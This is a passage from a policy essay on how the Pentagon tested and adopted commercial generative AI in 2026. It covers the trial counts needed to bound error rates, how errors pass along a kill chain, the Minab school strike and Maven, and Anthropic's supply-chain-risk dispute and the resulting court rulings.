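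In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official saying that the department was "moving at wartime speed". But seven months is far longer than 30 days, and a department that had given up checking commercial models would have met the July date. A former official who had worked on such tests told Nextgov that preparing a model for the platform was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, and anticipate what people will ask. Nextgov doesn't explain why the July date slipped, so some of the delay may have been engineering work.

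In the same period, the Pentagon added to its security rules with a new manual on cyber testing that covers all of its systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). The manual and the recovery of the cyber team suggest that security testing held up considerably better than other kinds.

### What security accreditation covers

ChatGPT Mil is accredited at "Impact Level 5", which Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, describes as a cloud-security standard for certain sensitive unclassified information.

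An OpenAI official suggested using ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance records, among other uses. A clerk might upload two lists of spare parts and ask for a combined one. If the model left out a line, a unit could go on exercise without fuel pumps. This could happen even if no spy saw the lists, the model stayed inside its environment, and every security control worked.

The tests that the former official described look for ways into and out of the system. The description doesn't mention checking whether the model's answers are correct. A good security test can prevent some errors, since an attacker who slips false text into a document can make a model give a wrong answer, but most errors occur without an attacker.

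Keeping the platform's models out of combat reduces the harm an error can do, but their intended uses still include planning and logistics. Shanahan expected that people might use frontier models for intelligence analysis and operational plans, where a model making things up would have "serious consequences". Khlaaf likewise warned that small errors in administrative work could build up and reach people making military decisions.

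### How many trials it takes

Suppose testers give the tool that suggests buildings reports about buildings whose use they already know. They count a failure whenever it suggests a building with no military use, and they find no failures. How strong this evidence is depends on how many reports they tried.

If the tool really fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is

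(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The testers want to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. They therefore need enough trials that a tool with a 1% failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

To show with 95% confidence that a tool fails less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 trials without a failure. A hundred would be too few, because a tool that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing them all. To rule out a failure rate of 0.01%, the boundary between safety integrity levels 3 and 4, they need 29,956. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the number of trials needed. These numbers are minimums. If the tool fails once, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim.

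If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each answer, 299 trials take about 50 hours. The larger number takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work for one person.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the real job. Three hundred reports on one village, written by the same unit in the same week, may amount to only a few trials, because one misunderstood abbreviation could affect them all. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and then misidentified vehicles in a desert. It adds that engineers who keep adjusting a system to suit its test site can make it worse elsewhere, even in places its training data covered.

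The count of trials starts again with each new version of the model, because the calculation assumes that *p* stayed the same in every trial. When engineers change a line of ordinary software, they can often trace which functions it affects and retest those. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a retrained language model, which may have improved on most reports but got worse on those that mention schools. If the Pentagon replaced its model every month and wanted to rule out a 0.01% failure rate each time, it would need about 31 people checking answers full-time.

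Automation makes this much easier. A computer can do the scoring when testers already know the right answers, and under the testing manual they should automate as much as they can. They can also reuse the questions on the next version if no developer has seen them. Collecting 30,000 realistic reports about buildings whose use is known is the expensive part, but testers have to do it only once for each task and then keep the collection up to date. They would also have to leave these reports out of the benchmark datasets that the Pentagon can give companies under the 2025 contracts.

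Each new task needs its own trials, with new questions. Evidence that a model reads surveillance reports correctly is very weak evidence that it can plan disaster relief, another suggested use of ChatGPT Mil. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for each of 20 office tasks would take 5,980 trials, which an organisation of the Pentagon's size could easily run. No public document shows whether it has done anything similar. The court in Anthropic's case found that the Pentagon tests new Claude models on prompts that imitate real applications, but did not say how many trials it runs.

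### Whether the safety framing lowered assurance

On this record, "fall" is the wrong word for part of what premise 4 describes, because the Pentagon never had a demanding test for generative AI that it later relaxed. Its rules had a gap, and in 2023 it dealt with this mostly by holding back. Kathleen Hicks said that year that most commercial models weren't mature enough to meet the ethical principles. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon was offering such models to its whole workforce. It had come to want less information about the models before it started using them. Independent oversight of weapons did clearly fall, and that affected much more than AI.

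The Pentagon had its own reasons for most of these changes. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth's order to cut the testing office, cites redundant work, faster deployment and savings of more than $300 million a year, and doesn't mention AI. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the department was trying to shrink its whole workforce by 5 to 8% at the time. The cuts reached the teams that oversee tests of aircraft, ships and tanks, which a redefinition of AI safety is unlikely to explain. Khlaaf mentioned the cuts first when she explained to DefenseScoop why she thought testing had become less rigorous.

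The developers' framing doesn't explain why the testing manual excludes generative AI either, at least by the testers' own account, which was that the test methods were immature. They arguably excluded too much. While a chatbot that answers any question is difficult to test, a language model that sorts reports into two piles could be tested with the manual's secret test set without much difficulty. The broad exclusion looks like caution by testers who were writing new rules for a fast-moving technology.

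The framing might also have contributed more indirectly. Developers and safety institutes put a lot of effort into testing whether models could help with bioweapons or hacking. If some of those researchers had worked on measuring errors in ordinary military tasks instead, the methods for doing so might have matured sooner. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the testers were waiting for such methods, or that the researchers would otherwise have chosen this work.

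The developers did supply evidence that could fill the gap. When DefenseScoop asked about testing with or for the Pentagon, Anthropic's official cited "rigorous safety testing", an AI management certificate, and leaderboards on which its models did well at resisting manipulation and avoiding false statements. None of this measured performance on military tasks, so it supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about general evaluations. But the reply had little to do with catastrophe, and a company that had never mentioned human extinction could have given it too.

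The official also said that Anthropic does not share its model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to seek access to trained parameters when they help draft contracts. The catastrophic-risk framing could give a company a respectable reason to refuse, since developers' safety frameworks treat stolen weights as a serious danger. But a developer would guard its weights anyway, because they are its most valuable trade secret.

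The case that the framing influenced policy is strongest for the January 2026 strategy. The strategy assumes a race with China, which developers had often invoked when they announced their defence work. It also uses "alignment", a developers' term, to describe the risk that officials should accept. An official who reads it might think the danger of moving fast is that a model will disobey, and overlook the danger that it will misread a supply list. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a similar confusion. However, Hegseth used the word to dismiss the concern. American officials were also worrying about China's military long before these companies existed, so the developers can be only partly responsible for the sense of urgency.

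The framing therefore explains almost none of the lost testing capacity. It may explain a small part of the hurry, and perhaps more of officials' willingness to treat general evaluations as relevant evidence. Even that last effect is a guess until a published procurement file shows an official citing a developer's safety tests as a reason to skip one of the Pentagon's.

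## Evidence from military operations

Premise 6 of the co-option argument starts with the claim that weaker assurance harms civilians and the armed forces themselves. A wartime mistake supports this only if a model contributed to the mistake and better testing would probably have prevented it. Reporters have learned a lot about which models armies used in Gaza and Iran, but much less about whether those models contributed to mistakes or whether better testing would probably have prevented them.

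### Intercepted calls in Gaza

The clearest reported error by a language model comes from Gaza, where an Associated Press investigation found that Israeli forces were using such models to translate intercepted Arabic. In the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf retold one case in which a model confused "payment" with "payload", and people were put on a target list before somebody caught the mistake.

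Testers with a set of recorded calls could plausibly have found this fault in advance, so the case fits Khlaaf's argument fairly well. But the human check worked in this case. Khlaaf expects that people under pressure will often skip the check. That is likely, but we can't tell from one caught mistake how many others got through. The army was Israel's, so the case is evidence about the models but not about American testing.

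### Claude and the Maven Smart System

American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command platform, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, whose account appears in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield. It also worked out which unit was best placed to strike a target, and suggested how to attack and with what weapons.

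Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Washington Post for the claim that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Khlaaf says the Pentagon has confirmed using Claude through Maven for targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, referred only to "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

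Maven was helping to find targets before Anthropic and Palantir became partners. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, records that Central Command credited Maven's image-recognition software with helping to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A report that "Maven" suggested a target therefore doesn't mean that Claude suggested it.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but teams work in parallel, so each target could have received more attention than that. If 50 teams had shared the work (a hypothetical number), each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. Defense One (2026) nevertheless argued that Maven let the process move faster than people could validate its steps.

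The speed has not brought obvious military success. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American forces had struck 13,000 targets after about a month, and by July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still fighting in November. But former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, blamed leaders who "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If Feldstein is right, better testing of the models would not have helped much.

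Kane and Chaudhry suggest a more direct way that weak testing could hurt an army. In their account, operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has established when it fails, and then they work around it. This is plausible, but Kane and Chaudhry give no example from the war.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and UN News (2026) quoted a figure of more than 168. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and in late November O'Connor gave 156, including 120 children. The mission found both boys and girls among the dead, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

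President Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible for the strike. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only country in the fighting known to have Tomahawks. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime. It concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) adds that the mission rejected the idea that the missiles had been meant for the military site next door. Even if the missiles were aimed at the school building, the planners may not have known it was a school, and most of the reporting about AI concerns what they thought the building was.

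The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the neighbouring base and that someone fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, as Defense One reported. Accounts of what went wrong after that come mostly from unnamed people:

- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* put the fault on people. Anyone who relied on old records, and did not compare recent satellite pictures with earlier ones, could easily have taken the site for a military target.
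- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected.
- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on people involved in the internal review. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it among the recommended targets, and some staff trusted Maven too much.

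These accounts are compatible. Together they describe software that was given a bad record and produced a bad recommendation, which nobody stopped. The sources differ mainly over how much of the blame belongs to the software. EconoTimes' summary attributes the recommendation to Maven and doesn't mention Claude. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the role of AI remained unproven.

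If the Bloomberg account is right, testing Claude for accuracy would probably not have saved the school, because a model that reads a false record correctly will still repeat the error. A hazard analysis of the whole targeting system might have, since an out-of-date record is one of the first failures an engineer would list. One remedy would be to show planners the date of each record and require a recent satellite picture before a strike. The case therefore supports Khlaaf and Myers West's demand that engineers assess a system in its actual use, but it is poor evidence for the narrower claim that unreliable language models kill civilians.

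Bloomberg's sources also said that the military's civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. That would be a loss of assurance in the ordinary sense, but the missing check was a team of people, who would have been just as useful if the planners had used paper files. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that it "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI can speed up that kind of error if it just copies what the military already does.

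### How errors pass along the kill chain

In July 2026 Airwars and the AI Now Institute published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project about this problem. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that military AI is usually a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, whose outputs feed into one another. Some are language models, and others are older kinds of software such as image recognition.

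The American military commonly divides the kill chain into six stages, called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An invented example shows how one wrong word could travel through them:

1. **Find.** A model transcribes a shopkeeper's call about a payment as a call about a payload, so he becomes a suspect.
2. **Fix.** Other software locates his phone, correctly.
3. **Track.** A drone follows him, also correctly, and records everyone he visits.
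4. **Target.** A planner opens a file containing a transcript, a location and a list of contacts. It looks like three pieces of evidence, but all of it depends on one word.
5. **Engage.** The weapon hits exactly where the planner aimed it.
6. **Assess.** Staff compare the result with the file and record a success. The shopkeeper's contacts become new suspects.

Only one stage made a mistake of its own. In a worse case, every stage can. If each of six stages is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and nobody catches any of them, then the whole chain is right

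0.9^6 ≈ 53%

of the time. That is alarming for a set of parts that each sound fairly good. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chain is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, none caught | 53% |
| People correct 1 error in 10 at each stage | 57% |
| People correct half the errors at each stage | 74% |
| People correct 9 errors in 10 at each stage | 94% |
| All six stages fail together from one shared cause, never caught | 90% |

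The human check makes more difference than anything else in the table. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for other evidence. A staff with a strong automation bias might be near the second row, while an alert staff with enough time might be near the fourth. This is why Khlaaf calls the line between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice". She is right about a reviewer who approves everything, but the table also shows that the line matters more when the review is good.

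A shared cause is harder to catch than independent errors, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. When errors are independent, the stages may produce conflicting results, and an attentive planner can notice that the photograph doesn't match the transcript. When every stage relies on the same outdated record, the results are consistent, and a person who checks them against that record may accept them too. Minab seems to have been a failure of this kind.

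### Measured accuracy

Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the "baseline accuracy and reliability" of these systems is 30 to 60%, which she considered little different from indiscriminate targeting. She named no source, but her range is close to some Pentagon figures Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

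Those figures are at least two years old and describe software that recognises objects in pictures, so they don't measure how well Claude reads a report. For language models, Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which frontier models made up answers to about 27 to 85% of short factual questions. But HalluLens dates from April 2025, so it tested older models than those available during the war. It also asks models to answer from memory, whereas an analyst would normally give the model the documents to read, which makes memory less important and misreading a bigger concern.

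Testing Khlaaf's range would require error rates for current models on tasks such as translating noisy calls or comparing a target record with a recent photograph. The Pentagon may have some, since it compares new Claude models' responses with human ones before approving the models, but it has not published any. Anthropic can't supply them because it doesn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Khlaaf's range is therefore unsupported as a description of the language models used in 2026, though nobody outside the Pentagon has a better number.

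Her range also illustrates an objection that Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) raise in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They sort military systems by what they do, including processing intelligence, recommending targets, steering weapons, managing supplies and handling paperwork. They want critics to name the system they mean, because a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. For example, a poor score at spotting tanks in fog is a serious problem for an image-recognition tool but is irrelevant to a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

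This objection applies only partly to the kill-chain project, which separates the algorithms before examining how they combine. In *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Feldstein similarly describes AI targeting as a stack of surveillance, data and battle-management software. A single accuracy figure for the whole stack loses the benefit of examining its parts separately.

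### The comparison with human analysts

Defenders of military AI can reply that it should be compared with tired people working under time pressure. People make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed staff. By the same six-stage calculation, if human analysts were right 84% of the time at each stage and nobody caught their errors, the whole chain would be right only 35% of the time. Either real chains have checks that the calculation leaves out, or human targeting is much less accurate than people admit.

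The reply is sound, but the available figures don't yet show machines outperforming people. In the Pentagon's own comparison, human analysts were better at recognising objects. They may not have been working at wartime speed, though, and a fair test would require them to.

Even if software were as accurate as human staff, it could lead to more mistaken strikes, because it lets an army strike more targets. To use invented daily totals, if a staff approves 100 targets a day with 84% accuracy, 16 are wrong. If software lets the same staff approve 1,000 a day with the same accuracy, 160 are wrong. Accuracy would have to rise to 98.4% to keep the number at 16. An army could instead use the time saved to check each target more carefully, and then civilians might be safer than before. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm.

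Khlaaf answers that machines fail differently from people. When a language model recommends a target, it is hard to tell whether the model relied on faulty data, followed its instructions or made something up. She also says that AI fails in situations unlike its training, which are common in war. That claim is too strong for current models. The models that found new weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 were not repeating something they had seen. But a mathematician can check a claimed weakness step by step, while a planner given a fluent mistranslation may have only the recording to check it against.

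A better reason to treat machine errors differently is that they repeat. A model that misunderstands a dialect will introduce errors into every file in the system, while an analyst with the same misunderstanding affects only the files she handles. Feldstein similarly warns that design flaws can lead to "outsized problems". Errors also repeat in human organisations. Every planner who opened the file on the school in Minab would have found the same outdated record, with or without Maven.

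## Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out, so Central Command could still use it in the opening days of the war. The dispute is a useful test of the co-option argument because Anthropic is among the developers best known for warning about catastrophe, and it lost its place in defence work over limits it defended partly on safety grounds.

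### From the January order to the May agreements

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms for the Pentagon were already broad, and by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations.

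On 9 January Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), he wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security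 and the other as essential to it.

The District Court and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* record most of what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the designation and tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company; OpenAI announces its own agreement |
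| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 4 March | A senior Pentagon official emails Amodei that "we are very close" to a deal |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces agreements with seven other companies |
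| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon |

The May agreements covered classified networks. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists the suppliers as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI) and Reflection AI, a startup that had not yet announced a commercial product.

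### Reliability and principle

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Amodei wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer suggests that Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle.

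He objected to surveillance mainly on principle. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that where it was legal, the law had not caught up with AI. A more reliable model would make this problem worse, because it could piece together a person's life from purchased records more accurately. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) likewise gave unreliability as the reason for the limit on weapons and "fundamental rights" as the reason for the limit on surveillance.

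The private emails mostly match. In January Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also defended the surveillance limit on practical grounds, saying Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The objection to weapons was also partly one of principle. In an essay that month he called for "bright red lines" on both subjects, and the company told the court that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Still, by its own account Anthropic could drop the limit on weapons once models were reliable enough and proper oversight existed.

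This is a system-safety argument. Anthropic named a product and a use, and treated the lack of evidence that the product was fit for that use as a reason not to go ahead. But the argument is incomplete, because "not reliable enough" implies a threshold and neither of the company's February statements specified one. Neither gave an error rate, a list of hazards or a test result that would have changed the company's mind.

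### Accuracy in the uses already under way

Khlaaf thought the public was arguing about the wrong thing. She wrote that attention to red lines was "papering over" the real problem, which was that generative AI makes things up. If Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, she argued, it was also too unreliable for decision support, and for the drone-swarm technology that she said Anthropic had proposed. She called the company's stance "safety theater". (Amodei used the same phrase about OpenAI's safeguards in a leaked internal post. In Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, he apologised for its tone.)

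Her inference doesn't always hold, because a person who checks the model's answers can remove some of its errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is wrong 5% of the time and the army will tolerate 0.5%. The model is unfit to act alone but acceptable with a reviewer who catches at least 90% of its errors. MIL-STD-882E makes a similar distinction when it calls for less analysis of software whose commands a person must complete. But whoever relies on the reviewer has to show that the reviewer catches that many errors, and Anthropic's statements contained no evidence on this.

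Khlaaf's claim about where the attention went is better supported. The Pentagon's testing rules are strictest for autonomous weapons and may not cover a tool that only suggests targets to an officer. Anthropic's limit therefore applied to the most strictly tested use but not to target suggestion, which faced much weaker tests and was the use under way in Iran.

The limit could still have mattered, since the Pentagon can change its own rules. Hegseth's January strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that don't come from statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, but a ban in a supplier's contract would have stayed in force.

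### OpenAI's published limits

OpenAI said that its agreement had three red lines. Nobody could use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two sound like Anthropic's limits, yet OpenAI's contract also let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". The wording that OpenAI published helps explain how it managed both:

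| Subject | Published wording | What it adds to existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Little, since the clause permits whatever policy permits |
| High-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" | Little, for the same reason |
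| Surveillance, original text | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities" | Little |
| Surveillance, added on 2 March | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, even with personal data bought commercially | A real restriction, since agencies can legally buy such data |

Critics said that OpenAI had mostly restated existing law. That is fair for weapons and automated decisions. It is less fair for surveillance after the March amendment, which dealt with the purchased records that Amodei had complained about. The critics' main worry there is the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, the government has long claimed a right to keep data about Americans that it picks up while spying on foreigners, and it calls this "incidental" collection. Brad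 Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told the publication that the wording was "no guardrail at all". (He co-founded a political group that gets some of its money from Anthropic.)

OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, said that only releasing the full contract could settle what its terms mean. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services under this agreement. Carson doubted that the contract contained any such provision.

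The company also said about weapons that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. The published text only partly supports this. The clause requiring testing cites the directive on autonomous weapons by its 2023 date, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The difference became important in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

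OpenAI also answered that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only deployment rules out some weapons, such as a drone that has to work without a radio link, but not the kind of system CSIS described, in which software on a server picks targets and passes them to separate weapons. OpenAI's monitoring might catch such a use. Anthropic, by contrast, had a plain contractual ban but no technical means of enforcing it.

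Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in either use that Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The dispute was therefore less about what the military would do next than about whether a supplier could set limits on the military's use of its technology.

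### The supply-chain designation

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, explained the designation in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained about the company's public statements and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

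A safety engineer could share some of Michael's concerns, since a model that nobody can fully inspect may well behave unexpectedly, but those concerns apply to every frontier model. The government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model, and in May it agreed to put Anthropic's competitors' products on classified networks. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic. At a hearing that month, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

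That worry is the best part of the Pentagon's case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) described the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a vital tool. A commander who builds a plan around Claude needs to know that the next version will still do the job. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release, which makes the military more dependent on how suppliers train them.

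### The rulings of August and September

The case went to two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. One is a military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and challenges to it go to an ordinary trial court. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across the government and sends this kind of challenge straight to the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The decisions differ as follows:

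| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| The risk the law covers | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system | "Any person" manipulating a product so that it fails to work |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns hostile acts | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Harmless, since Anthropic could respond later |
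| Result | Designation set aside, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems |

Lin called the government's record "slim". Anthropic had shown, without rebuttal, that it could not change or shut down a deployed model. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and the government later sought to work with Anthropic on Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticising it.

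Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he accepted that Anthropic might shape Claude "with noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law applies based on what a company does, not why. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but he did not consider this decisive because the company trains each new version and the Pentagon can't keep using AI "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

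This reasoning raises the question of how far the Pentagon can rely on its own tests. It tests each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin noted that the record did not explain why those tests would miss a harmful change. Good tests would give the Pentagon less to fear from a supplier it distrusts. But if it can't rely on them to catch a model that stops working, it can't rely on them very far to catch ordinary mistakes either. The government can partly answer that a deliberately hidden fault is harder to find than a random one.

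Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering deceptive and subversive acts but not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her point matters for safety engineering, which depends on suppliers admitting what their products can't do. After this ruling, a developer that thinks its model is unfit for some use can still report the weakness to the Pentagon, but insisting on a contractual ban is risky.

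On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggested different threats. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, was among those who urged the court to take the case.

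The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Going into December, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. But Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with defence contractors on unrelated work. Both rulings could face years of appeals.

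### Three readings of the dispute

The dispute counts heavily against the strong version of the co-option argument, in which developers used the language of safety to get military work on easy terms. A company that used safety only as a way into defence work would have signed. Anthropic instead risked, by its own estimate, 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and billions of dollars in total for 2026, which is good evidence that it meant what it said. Its defenders can say that this refutes the whole argument, but it barely affects the weak version, which concerns the effects of that language on officials. Anthropic had also given way on nearly everything else.

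The courts disagree about whether Anthropic lost its access because of its safety commitment. The D.C. Circuit attributed the loss to the company's refusal to accept a contract term, while Judge Lin attributed it to the publicity. She thought the record plausibly supported the idea that the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal once it had punished Anthropic. If she is right, Anthropic was designated because it argued in public, and a company that held the same position discreetly might have avoided the designation.

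Critics can read the same events as support for their argument. Anthropic says it had served the military on classified networks since June 2024. It held cloud security approvals and a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, but none of those checks measures accuracy. When Anthropic said its product wasn't reliable enough for one use, the Pentagon did not accept its offer of joint research, and the two sides exchanged contract language instead. But the Pentagon said it didn't want that use, so it may have seen nothing to test. It also ran its own evaluations of each Claude model, but outsiders can't judge the results. The dispute shows, as Khlaaf complains, that the two sides were not fighting over accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model was in use without adequate testing.

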